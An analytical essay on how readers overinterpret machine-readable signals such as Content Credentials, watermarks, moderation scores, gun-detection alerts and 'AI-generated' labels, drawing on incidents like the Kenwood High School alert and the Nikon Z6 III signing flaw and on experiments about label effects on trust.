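# Designing machine-readable signals that readers do not overinterpret

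## What these signals state and how they are misread

A machine-readable signal is a structured statement that software attaches to a piece of content, a person or an AI model. Its reader can be a person, an institution or another program, such as a teacher looking at a percentage beside an essay, a police department looking at a face match, or a website's code checking whether a field is true or false. Signals are useful because they are short. A moderator can't study every image that users upload, but can sort the images by a number. But this brevity means that the details needed to interpret the number (what the system tested, on whom, when and with what error rate) are usually somewhere else, often on a documentation page that the reader never opens.

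Overinterpretation means drawing a conclusion that a signal does not support. Designers try to prevent it with qualifiers, the parts of a signal that specify a limit, such as an error rate, a date or a permitted use. It is difficult to do this while keeping the signal worth reading.

### Four kinds of signal

A provenance mark is signed metadata or a watermark that records where content came from or how someone edited it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for such marks, known publicly as Content Credentials. In one C2PA example, Alice sends Bob a video containing alarming allegations, and Bob opens it in an application that reads the credentials. He learns which organisation published the video and that nobody has changed it since it was signed.

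Confidence scores are numbers or phrases that express how sure a system is of an output. OpenAI runs a free moderation service that developers use to screen text and images for harmful content. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment or violence. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence.

Flags and safety labels turn a measurement into an alert or a short notice. A flag is a yes-or-no or colour-coded alert that software raises by comparing a score with a cut-off. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, a system that searches camera images for objects that look like guns and alerts staff when it finds one. A safety label can be as simple as a "sensitive content" notice over a photo.

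Model cards are longer, structured documents that state what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. OpenAI's guide to its moderation model contains the sort of information that belongs on a model card. It states that the model does not classify audio, which someone building an app to screen voice messages would want to know before choosing it. It also has a table showing which categories work on images and which work only on text.

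Signals about the same object can carry different kinds of information. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on synthetic images as evidence, draws this distinction between provenance credentials and after-the-fact detectors. A credential records what a signer asserted about a file's history, while a detector estimates the file's origin from the finished file alone. A reader who sees that a photo has no credential and a low detector score would therefore be wrong to count these as two passes on the same test.

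### From measurement to action

A measured result usually passes through two stages before a person acts on it, and each stage can drop information. One program encodes the result in a field, and another displays it or acts on it.

OpenAI's moderation service illustrates the encoding stage. The model produces its 13 scores, and the service also returns a true-or-false value for each category and one overall field, "flagged", which is true if the model classifies the content as potentially harmful. An application that checks only this field reduces 13 scores to a single yes or no. OpenAI suggests starting with the field and then inspecting the categories and scores, and it tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". This caution is justified because a chatbot's refusal to help build a weapon can be flagged for discussing weapons.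 The overall field then has the same value for the refusal as for the instructions.

The description of a signal can also become stronger as the signal passes from one program to another. Mozilla.ai publishes a tool that wraps OpenAI's service for other developers, and its documentation page, *OpenAI Moderation*, describes the output as a "calibrated" probability for each category plus a "verdict". Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the stated thing turns out to be true. OpenAI's guide describes the scores as the model's confidence and doesn't claim that they are calibrated. An earlier version, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". A developer who reads only Mozilla.ai's page therefore sees a stronger claim than OpenAI makes about the same number.

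An incident at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County on 20 October 2025 shows most clearly how people act on these signals. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. Omnilert issued a gun alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 three trained reviewers, one of them from the police department, had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. That should have ended the matter, because under the district's procedure only validated alerts go to the police. But other staff also receive the notifications, "for awareness purposes". At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

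In 19 minutes, "this object has some characteristics of a firearm" had become "a suspicious person with a weapon", with no new evidence and despite a cancellation in between. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of chips, recounts that officers pointed guns at him and handcuffed him.

Maryland's inspector general for education later investigated, and The Banner, a local news outlet, reported the findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. Zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation text. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking with the police, who had already cleared the grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert. According to WMAR, the inspector general also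 said that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

### Overinterpretation is different from error

The Kenwood alert was wrong because there was no gun. But the reviewers read it properly. They treated it as a reason to check the image, and cancelled the alert once they had. If the response had ended there, the error would have taken up two minutes of a few people's time.

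The war-film frame is the reverse case. Its high score is correct, because the frame depicts violence and the category covers any depiction of death, violence or injury. A moderator who suspends the uploader for threatening someone has read too much into a correct score. Provenance marks can be misread in the same way. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report on methods for authenticating media, describes cases where provenance information is technically accurate but may mislead depending on how software displays it.

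This difference affects the choice of remedy. Better accuracy might have spared Allen, in the case of the gun detector, but it would not help the person who posted the film still, which the violence classifier had already labeled correctly.

Programs also overinterpret signals. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) uses a rubric of 16 yes-or-no items to audit language models' explanations of personal sensor data. One item is whether the response presents an anomaly as a serious clinical or personal problem, such as burnout or a depressive episode, without sufficient evidence. The overreach score is the fraction of items marked "yes", so a response with four faults scores 0.25. Graders must ignore how helpful or fluent the response is, which seems right because a fluent explanation can be just as unsupported as a clumsy one.

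### Threshold, false positive rate and base rate

A threshold is the cut-off at which software turns a score into a flag. *SGMCE* (2026), a paper on identifying malaria parasites in blood smears, describes a detector that keeps any candidate parasite scoring above 0.25. A second rule then flags those scoring 0.30 or less as suspected mistakes for a human to review. It flagged 34 of 737 detections. A candidate at 0.31 isn't flagged, though it may look nearly identical under the microscope to one at 0.30 that is.

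The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that a system wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are positive. People often confuse the two. Suppose a system with a false positive rate of 0.1% examines 100,000 camera scenes, 10 of which contain a gun, so the base rate is 1 in 10,000. The system will wrongly flag about 100 of the 99,990 harmless scenes. Even if it catches all 10 guns, only 10 of roughly 110 alerts, or about 9%, will be right. Someone who hears that the system wrongly flags one harmless scene in a thousand, and concludes that an alert is 99.9% likely to be real, overestimates that likelihood by a factor of about eleven.

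Omnilert's gun-detection system has sent Baltimore County staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, The Banner reported from the inspector general's findings. This figure is a share of alerts, but it is easy to misquote as a false positive rate of 99%. A false positive rate is the share of harmless scenes that trigger an alert, which nobody has counted here. The figure also isn't quite the share of alerts that were correct, because a camera that detects a police officer's holstered gun has found a real gun that needs no response.

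### Six misreadings

Most overinterpretation takes one of six forms, though a single incident can involve several.

1. The reader takes one property for another, most often origin for truth. Bob sees a valid credential on Alice's video and concludes that the allegations in it are accurate. C2PA is explicit that provenance information alone cannot establish this. AI labels invite a related mistake: in an experiment in *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), participants took a yes-or-no "made with AI" label as a risk warning, when all it disclosed was how the text came about. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier label studies, that provenance labels can shift judgments beyond what they establish about accuracy.

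2. The reader takes one unit for another. A teacher sees "40%" on an essay and thinks there is a 40% chance that the student cheated, when the figure in Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* is the share of qualifying text that the company's detector marked as likely AI-generated.

3. A missing signal passes for a clean result. Seven of the 13 categories in OpenAI's moderation service work only on text, and if a developer submits an image alone, the service returns a score of 0 for all seven. One of them is sexual content involving minors. A zero there looks like reassurance and means only that the model did not check the image for it (OpenAI has a separate image classifier for approved organisations). Researchers fall for filler values too. The author of *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), a paper on the confidence that language models state in their answers, had to correct a first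 version in which every dramatic result came from values that the analysis software had supplied and the models had never produced.

4. The reader takes a threshold for certainty. A technician who deletes every detection that carries the "suspected mistake" flag in *SGMCE* will throw away some real parasites. The paper warns of exactly this, calling the flag a diagnostic aid.

5. The reader carries a result beyond the population, version or date that the makers tested. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration. A developer who picked 0.8 as the blocking point in March could be blocking different posts by autumn without having touched the code.

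6. The reader takes a description for an instruction to act. A face match describes a resemblance between two images, and a detective makes an arrest on it.

The sixth has done the most visible harm. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed on suspicion of check fraud after a face match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges once Osorio showed he had not been at the bank. According to the complaint, department policy treated face matches only as leads, not as proof of identity. If that is true, the detective ignored the qualifier. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the judge has decided only that the case can proceed.

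In a similar case in Florida, Richard Dillon told police he had been more than 300 miles from the crime, but they relied on a face match to reject his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Dillon was later cleared and has sued. CBS News counts over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The count shows that the problem recurs but not how often, because nobody has compared it with the number of matches that police handled properly.

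### Ignoring a useful signal

Readers can also disregard a signal that deserves attention. The Kenwood principal overread the alert and missed its cancellation within the same 15 minutes. The alerts do have some value. County councilman Julian Jones, who had asked for the review, said the school system and the police shared examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes, though the joint statement from Baltimore County Public Schools doesn't describe any. Going by the inspector general's figure, a staff member who ignored every alert would be right more than 99% of the time, but would also ignore an alert about a real gun.

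Most remedies reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Raising a threshold cuts false alarms but misses more real cases. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts. With a shorter list, fewer people might overreact, but fewer might catch a reviewer's mistake. A disclaimer strong enough to make teachers distrust every score could likewise lead them to dismiss accurate ones.

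A fair test of a design has to count both believing false content and doubting true content as failures. *Beyond "Made with AI"* does this by measuring truth discernment, which is how well people separate true content from false. People who believe everything or doubt everything score badly on this measure. An indicator showing how much of a text's content had verified support led to better discernment than either a yes-or-no AI label or no label.

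## Provenance marks: what a signature or watermark proves

Content Credentials use the same certificate technology that lets a browser confirm it has reached the right website, which makes them hard to tamper with unnoticed. The signature establishes whether a file has changed since a particular camera, program or organisation signed it. Because this check is reliable, viewers can easily mistake it for proof that the content is true. A valid signature on a photo of a flooded street doesn't establish that the street flooded, which is what most viewers want to know.

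### How software builds a credential

Suppose a photographer takes that photo with a camera that supports the standard. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, sets out what happens in roughly four steps:

1. The camera's software writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. They can cover the camera model, the time, the place and anything done to the image.
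2. The software computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if the image data changes. It stores this as an assertion too, called the hard binding, which ties the other statements to this file and no other.
3. It lists the assertions in a structure called the claim and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds that in the file. "Content Credential" is the non-technical name for a manifest.

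The only compulsory assertions are the hard binding and a record of actions such as "created" or "edited", according to an explainer by C2PA (2025). So two photos with the same icon can have very different amounts of recorded history. If an editor later opens a photo in a program that supports the standard, the program can write a new manifest that lists the original as an "ingredient", which extends the recorded history.

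The viewer's software then recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one, verifies the signature, and checks whether the issuer of the signer's certificate is on a trust list.

### Well-formed, valid and trusted

The design guidance that C2PA publishes for developers defines three states that a manifest can reach, each building on the one before.

| State | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
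|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | The manifest has the required parts, in the required form | Who signed it, and whether anything in it is accurate |
| Valid | The signature checks out, so nobody has altered the signed statements since | Whether anyone recognises the signer, and whether the statements were accurate at signing |
| Trusted | The signer's certificate traces back to a list that the viewer's software accepts | Whether the signer was honest or careful, and whether the scene or caption is true |

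"Trusted" is the term most likely to mislead, because here it describes a certificate, while in ordinary English a trusted photo is one you can believe. If a newspaper with a listed certificate captions an old flood photo "Main Street this morning" and signs it, the manifest reaches all three states even though the caption is false.

A signed history may be wrong, for example if the camera was never at the location recorded in the manifest. Even if the history is right, the picture may mislead because someone staged the scene. C2PA's explainer addresses the first problem, stating that credentials do not indicate whether provenance data is "true". On the second, Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* adds that how much readers should believe the content depends on how much they trust the signer.

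Readers can also misread failed checks. A manifest without a trusted time-stamp from an outside authority becomes invalid when the signer's certificate expires, even though the photo hasn't changed. Light editing in a program that doesn't support the standard also breaks the match between file and manifest. C2PA's guidance is inconsistent about such edits. It lists an intact hard binding as a condition of being well-formed, but it also gives an unrecorded edit, which breaks the binding, as an example of a manifest that is well-formed but not valid. The guidance recommends a warning for manifests that are well-formed but not valid and suggests hiding those that aren't well-formed, so one developer following it could show a warning for a cropped photo while another hides the same photo's manifest.

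Software can blur the states further. One open-source library for reading credentials returns only Invalid, Valid or Trusted. According to its documentation (*Enum ValidationState*, docs.rs), "Invalid" may also appear when validation is switched off. A developer who displays every "Invalid" result as "failed authenticity check" would therefore mislabel files that were never checked.

### Who made each statement

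The signature covers the whole manifest, but the signer isn't the source of everything in it. C2PA's guidance separates created assertions from gathered ones. Created assertions, such as a record of an edit the signing program made, come from the signer's own system. Gathered assertions come from elsewhere. They include typed-in names and captions, and metadata imported from older formats such as Exif, which anyone can edit. GPS coordinates can be either, depending on whether the camera recorded and signed them or someone entered them afterwards.

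The specification applies the same integrity checks to both kinds. A validator can confirm that a typed-in location hasn't changed since signing, but not that the photographer typed the right town. If someone sets a false date in a photo's Exif data before a program imports it, the validator can only check whether that false date has changed since signing.

The guidance recommends that developers distinguish the two kinds with labels such as "Recorded by the capture device" and "Entered by the creator". It defines four levels of disclosure, which determine where those labels appear. Level 1 is a small mark, normally the Content Credentials icon, which indicates that credentials exist. Level 2 is a short summary with the signer, the time-stamp if there is one, and how the file began. Level 3 has the full history, including edits and ingredients. Level 4 shows all the technical data, usually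 in a separate tool for journalists, forensic experts or lawyers.

Some layering is unavoidable because nobody wants to read an edit log under every photo. But the layers can separate the icon from the qualifiers readers need to interpret it. According to the guidance, the icon's similarity to the copyright and Creative Commons symbols gives it "a level of trust and authority". Readers see the icon at level 1, but the difference between a recorded location and a typed one appears only at levels 2 and 3. The guidance recommends flagging validation errors at level 1, but an unchecked caption triggers no warning because it hasn't failed validation.

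### A valid signature on a false history

In late August 2025, Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera through a firmware update. It aimed the accompanying Authenticity Service mainly at media organisations and creators who need high trustworthiness. By 4 September it had emerged that the camera could sign a photo it shouldn't, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported.

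Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* describes how Adam Horshack, who owns a Nikon Z6 III, found that the camera could sign a picture it had not taken. He used a Z6 III without signing credentials to photograph a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!", then moved the memory card to a second Z6 III that had them. He set the second camera to combine that picture with a new exposure, which he took with the lens cap on. The black frame added nothing, so the second camera produced a signed copy of the first picture. The copy passed as genuine in an online checking tool run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the technology.

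That could still be dismissed as a photo of a graphic, but Horshack's next attempt couldn't. He used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, encoded it in Nikon's raw file format and put it through the same multiple-exposure trick. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signed result was an exact digital copy of the AI image, and it validated.

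Nikon had suspended the service on 5 September, in a notice quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). The suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates, so cameras that already had one could still sign images. Nikon then confirmed that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported.

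Even after a certificate is revoked, false images can pass validation. Heise's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images. The specification suggests two possible reasons. A validator may skip the online check for revoked certificates, because the query can reveal to an observer which file someone is examining. A signature can also pass if a trusted time-stamp shows that it is older than the revocation. This rule is sensible when a company loses a key in June and wants its photos from May to remain valid, but it can also let false images pass if they were signed before the revocation.

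In this case the hash matched, the signature was real, and nobody had touched the file after signing. The fault was in what the firmware accepted as a capture. *Media Integrity and Authentication* warned in January 2026 that conventional offline devices such as cameras can't support high-confidence results without secure hardware. Secure hardware alone might not have stopped Horshack, because it protects the key and the signing code, and he fed a bad image into a signing process that otherwise worked. But the report also says that a secure design has to account for what goes into the protected component.

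C2PA has since tried to make such differences visible. Certificates issued under its conformance programme, which opened in 2025, record the signing product's security level. But when Microsoft published its report, there was no guidance on how to show that level to viewers, and a person looking at the photo may never see it.

Credentials are more reliable when the signer made the content. Microsoft's report affirms that the history is accurate only where Microsoft is the signer and both generation and signing happened online in a secure environment. An AI provider that signs its own output knows where the image came from, whereas a camera depends on whatever reaches its sensor and memory card. A credential is therefore generally better evidence that a known AI service made an image than that a camera recorded an event.

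### What a watermark detector can establish

An invisible watermark is a pattern embedded in the content. The generator makes tiny changes to pixels, sound or word choices, and a detector checks for the resulting pattern. Google's SynthID is a well-known example that marks AI-generated images, audio, video and text. Unlike a hash, which either matches or doesn't, a statistical watermark matches to some degree, so someone has to decide how strong a match must be to count. SynthID's text detector uses two thresholds to sort results into watermarked, not watermarked and uncertain.

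Detecting a watermark means that the content, or some of it, probably passed through a tool that embeds that mark. It doesn't establish how much the tool changed. *Media Integrity and Authentication* describes an attack that exploits this to discredit a real photograph. The attacker makes a trivial edit with an AI "fill" or "erase" feature, which returns a watermarked file. A checker that reads only the watermark may then present the photograph as AI-generated. A checker that also finds the manifest can show the original thumbnail and the edited region, so viewers can see that the edit was trivial.

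Some watermarks have nothing to do with AI. C2PA allows invisible watermarks that serve as identifiers, so that software can find a stored copy of the manifest after a website has stripped the original from the file. An ordinary photo can carry one. The meaning of a detection therefore depends on the watermarking scheme, which a notice reading only "watermark found" omits.

Failing to detect a watermark is much weaker evidence than detecting one. The content may come from a camera, another company's generator or an open-source model that adds no mark. Someone may also have removed the mark. Microsoft's report cites research that achieved near-perfect removal with little loss of image or audio quality. The evidence is weaker still for text, because paraphrasing damages the pattern and short passages offer little to measure. Reading "no watermark" as "made by a human" is an especially tempting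 form of the missing-signal mistake.

An uncertain result means that the score fell between the thresholds. It doesn't mean that AI wrote half the text, or that there is a 50% chance that AI wrote it. For most purposes, a reader should treat an uncertain result as no result.

The two technologies can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Microsoft's researchers examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints (codes computed from the content to find near-copies). Only 20 gave high confidence. In each of these, either the file had a valid manifest with a matching hash, or its watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file, so a watermark alone was never enough. If the watermark is found but the hash doesn't match, someone has probably edited the file, and the researchers advise against showing that result to the general public.

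More broadly, they recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave weaker ones to forensic specialists. That would prevent a lot of overreading, but until credentials are more common, most files will produce no result, and viewers may come to suspect genuine footage because it shows no result.

### What provenance labels do to trust

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to these marks, with 6,114 adults in Norway, the UK and the US. Each participant saw six news previews, each with a headline, an introduction and a photo. Three came from a relatively trusted outlet in the participant's country (NRK, BBC News or CBS News) and three from a less trusted one (ABC Nyheter, The Sun or HuffPost).

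The photos appeared with one of four levels of detail: no label; the Content Credentials logo; a panel with the source, date, place and a note on edits; or a full panel that added a verification statement and a longer edit history. These levels don't correspond exactly to the four in C2PA's guidance. Participants then rated the outlet and its images on seven-point scales. The table shows the change in points compared with no label.

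| Label | Trust in the outlet | Images seem fair, accurate and unbiased | Origin and history of the image seem clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Source, date, place, edit note | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full panel | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

In the pooled data, more detailed labels produced more trust, though in the US the logo alone had no effect. The gain was slightly larger for the less trusted outlets, by about 0.05 points for each step up in detail. Age, gender and politics did not detectably change the effect. Half a point is a noticeable shift for a caption under a photo, but the labels accounted for only about 2% of the variation within each person's trust ratings. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment displayed the labels more prominently than a news site probably would.

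Trattner and colleagues conclude that news organisations using such labels "can counter AI-generated disinformation and improve audience trust". The claim about trust has support, but they did not test the claim about disinformation. They deliberately left out generated images and did not measure whether people could tell true from false. A label that made readers trust everything half a point more, including fakes, would have produced the same result.

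The right-hand column is the most convincing part. People who saw who took a photo and when said that this was clearer to them, which is the purpose of a provenance label. The middle column is harder to defend. A credential can give someone a reason to think a photo is more accurate, for instance if its date fits the story, but no reason to think it is fair or unbiased. An editor who illustrates a small dip in share prices with a trader holding his head in his hands has made a slanted choice, even if the metadata is perfect. The researchers combined the three ratings into one scale, so the reported effects can't show whether only the accuracy ratings changed. The questions were also about the outlet's images of economic and financial topics in general, although participants had just seen three examples.

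Two details of the materials further weaken the case for reading this result as a success. First, the researchers often couldn't verify how the photos had been edited, so they used the same placeholder text for the edit notes. This is reasonable for an experiment, but it means that participants raised their ratings partly in response to an edit history that nobody had recorded. An outlet that invented its edit notes could expect the same benefit. Second, the full panel's verification statement is an editorial assurance, which goes beyond what a signature proves. Some of the increase from 0.29 to 0.50 may come from that assurance, and the design can't isolate its effect.

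The researchers see the extra gain for less trusted outlets as a way for those outlets to build trust, but it could equally be a sign that readers overinterpret the panel. In the survey the researchers used to choose outlets, 63% of people in the UK distrusted The Sun. Presumably most of them were thinking of its reporting. The creation date of a stock photo has no bearing on that, so a panel about the photo shouldn't make the newspaper seem more reliable.

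The researchers also found that the labels' effect on trust in the outlet disappeared once they controlled for how credible participants found the images. They infer that people trust an outlet more when they find its images credible. But participants gave both ratings in the same part of the questionnaire, and a good general impression could have raised both.

An earlier experiment by Feng and colleagues, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), tested C2PA labels on social media and had less favourable results. According to Trattner and colleagues, the labels helped people detect manipulative content but also reduced their trust in credible sources. Trattner and colleagues explain the contrast with their own results by the difference between social media and news sites. The choice of images probably contributed too, since their own study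 had no deceptive pictures for a label to expose. The 2023 study is older and covers a different setting, but it examined whether people doubt the right things, which is the more important outcome.

Some of the same researchers tried a simpler design in 2025. In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues created an "Image Trust Score" that condenses the metadata into a letter from A to E, modelled on the Nutri-Score grades on food packets. They tested colour and black-and-white versions against a C2PA label and no label, with 202 people in the UK and the US. Everyone who saw a score saw an A, so the study can't show how people would react to a lower grade.

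All three labels raised trust in the article, but none significantly changed trust in the image, even though they described only the image. The lack of a significant change in image trust may just reflect the small groups of around 50 people. The logo in the larger study changed image ratings by only 0.09 points, which is far too little for a sample of this size to detect. Of the participants who saw a label, 44% wrongly said that it indicated how trustworthy the article was.

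Even that figure probably understates overinterpretation. The answer key counted "how trustworthy the image is" as a correct reading, although the grade summarised the quality of the metadata. A thoroughly documented AI image could presumably earn an A. Participants found the "Image Trust Score" easier to understand than the C2PA label, but its name invites this error by implying more than the label does. Participants could click on the label or a question mark beside it for an explanation, but only 2% to 6% did, depending on the design.

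## "AI-generated" labels and what people infer when a label is missing

Many people who never open a photo's edit history will see a short "AI-generated" notice beside a post. Platforms add these notices when an uploader declares AI use, when a file's metadata, such as Content Credentials, records it, or when a detector finds signs of it. None of these involves checking whether the post is true.

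Readers tend to infer too much from an "AI-generated" label or its absence. They may conclude that labelled content is false, and that unlabelled content is real or even true. The same labelling policy can therefore make people too suspicious of an honest labelled post and too trusting of a dishonest unlabelled one.

### From "made with AI" to "false"

The most informative experiment on both mistakes varied origin and truth separately. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Each post had an image and a caption that made a claim. Half the claims were true. For both the true and the false claims, half the images were human-made and half were AI-generated, so an image's origin gave no clue to whether the claim was true.

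A control group saw no labels. A labelling group saw "AI-generated" on every AI image. For a mislabelling group, the researchers deliberately left four of the 12 AI images unlabelled and put the label on four of the 12 human-made ones. The table compares the control group with the other two groups combined.

| Claim | Image | Correct judgements when labels were present |
|---|---|---|
| False | AI-generated | Rose from 82.1% to 84.9% |
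| True | AI-generated | Fell |
| False | Human-made | Fell |
| True | Human-made | No detectable change |

The top row shows the benefit lawmakers hope for, with 28 more people in every thousand spotting a false claim. The second row shows the harm to honest posts. Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. People accepted 41% of true claims with labels and 43% without, and 28% of false claims either way. That result only just reached statistical significance, so it's weak evidence of harm, but there is no sign of a general improvement.

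Oddly, even the control group accepted fewer than half of the true claims. The researchers had asked everyone to identify posts with false claims, which presumably made people more suspicious. Someone scrolling through a feed is likely to be less suspicious, so the labels could have a larger or smaller effect on them.

The participants' reasoning has some basis, since in a real feed an AI-generated picture of a supposed news event may well be a sign that the event didn't happen. Höltervennhoff and colleagues took their posts from fact-checking sites and couldn't find enough true claims with AI images, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. This doesn't establish how often AI images accompany false claims, because fact-checkers mostly write about dubious posts. But a reader who has mostly seen AI images in hoaxes has some reason to be wary. Inferring that a claim is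 false because its image is AI-generated becomes less reliable as honest uses spread, and some news outlets already illustrate articles with AI-generated stock pictures.

A label's wording affects how much people infer from it. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans, each of whom saw one post with a misleading AI image. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), and a "manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share the post, while the labels that didn't mention AI made people less likely to say they would.

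The researchers also asked people how much each label helped them understand whether the content was true or false. In the second experiment, people rated "AI-generated" as more helpful than a label stating that the image could mislead people, by about 0.2 standard deviations. This is fairly direct evidence of overinterpretation, because the "AI-generated" label doesn't address truth. However, every image in these experiments was misleading, so people who treated the label as a warning happened to be right. The experiments can't show how the same habit affects responses to true posts.

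*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 respondents evaluated political news posts. Labels made AI images seem less authentic, as they should, but they also made respondents less inclined to believe the posts or share them, even when the claims were true.

### Where the results conflict

Other researchers have found that people judge origin and truth separately. *It Works When It Works* reports two online experiments in which labels on political images made people think humans had been less involved in creating them, whether or not AI had made them. The labels did not affect whether people thought the content was true or whether they intended to engage with it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), a survey experiment with messages about policies such as geoengineering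 and drug imports, labels did not change how persuasive the messages were.

The persuasion result does not necessarily conflict with the others. A photo of an explosion serves as evidence that there was an explosion, and learning that a program generated it destroys that evidence. Learning who wrote an argument for importing cheaper drugs doesn't make the argument any better or worse. *It Works When It Works* is harder to reconcile with the other results, because it also used political images. Perhaps its images mattered less to the claims, or its labels were less noticeable.

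In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight short posts about food safety and disease, in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 had written all eight, four accurate and four based on known rumours. Some carried a red notice that software had detected the text as AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale but raised the credibility of false ones, so it did not simply make readers more suspicious of whatever it was attached to.

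Lin and Zhang suggest that people associate machines with objectivity, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, but also with coldness, which hurts a careful explanation. They think China's optimism about AI may explain why their results differ from Western ones. People with more negative attitudes to AI marked down accurate posts more heavily, which fits part of this account.

The reported crossover may also have a simpler explanation. Lin and Zhang used a pretest to select accurate posts that people found credible and false posts that they didn't. If the notice only made readers less sure of their own judgement, it would pull both sets of ratings towards the middle and produce the same pattern. The study used only eight posts, all on health, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone designs a policy around it.

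The reason for using AI may also matter. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an earlier study in which people responded better to a generated news image when the outlet said it used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used AI to save money. A bare "AI-generated" label leaves readers to guess the reason.

### From "no label" to "real"

The idea that missing labels can mislead comes from research on fact-checking. After the 2016 US election, Facebook began attaching a "disputed" warning to some false news stories. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied how these warnings affected stories without one. They had 5,271 Americans rate 24 headlines, 12 of them false. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the warning.

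A warning cut the perceived accuracy of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. The perceived accuracy of false headlines without a warning rose from 0.220 to 0.229, because some people took the missing warning as a sign that the story had passed a check. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect and estimated that it was about a third the size of the warning's direct effect.

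A second study tested a conspicuous red "FALSE" stamp by asking 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. The stamp cut sharing of false headlines from 29.8% to 16.1%, but sharing of unstamped false headlines rose to 36.2%. When the researchers asked about the unstamped headlines afterwards, 38.3% of participants in the group that saw the stamps thought fact-checkers had verified them.

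*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes in its literature review that people still trust unlabelled items more after the labelling policy is explained to them. In Pennycook's second study, the explanation gave participants good grounds for doing so. They knew that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines and that those found true would carry no stamp. Of the 20 unstamped headlines, 16 were true, compared with half of the full set. Participants who trusted unstamped headlines more were reasoning correctly, but the four false headlines that the checkers hadn't reached also gained trust as a result.

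With AI labels, the equivalent inference is that unlabelled content is not AI-generated. First Draft, an organisation that worked on misinformation, raised this possibility early on in *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, calling it an "implied un-manipulated effect". Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested it in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026) with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with authentic news photos and six with images that AI had generated or altered. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images were labelled, as "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. For every post, the researchers asked participants whether the event in the image had really taken place.

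Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations, with no detectable difference between the two labels. People who saw labels also rated the unlabelled images as more authentic, by 0.057 standard deviations (0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1), or about a fifth of the effect on labelled images.

Among unlabelled images, authentic photos gained 0.024, while AI-generated images gained 0.011, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If only the authentic photos gained, that would be an improvement, because people would believe more in events that happened. But the difference between the two figures wasn't significant, and Pawelczyk and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to settle which images benefited.

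The experiments with 11,044 respondents also found that labelling only some AI content made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* reports only limited evidence for this effect. Given both results, the effect is probably real but small.

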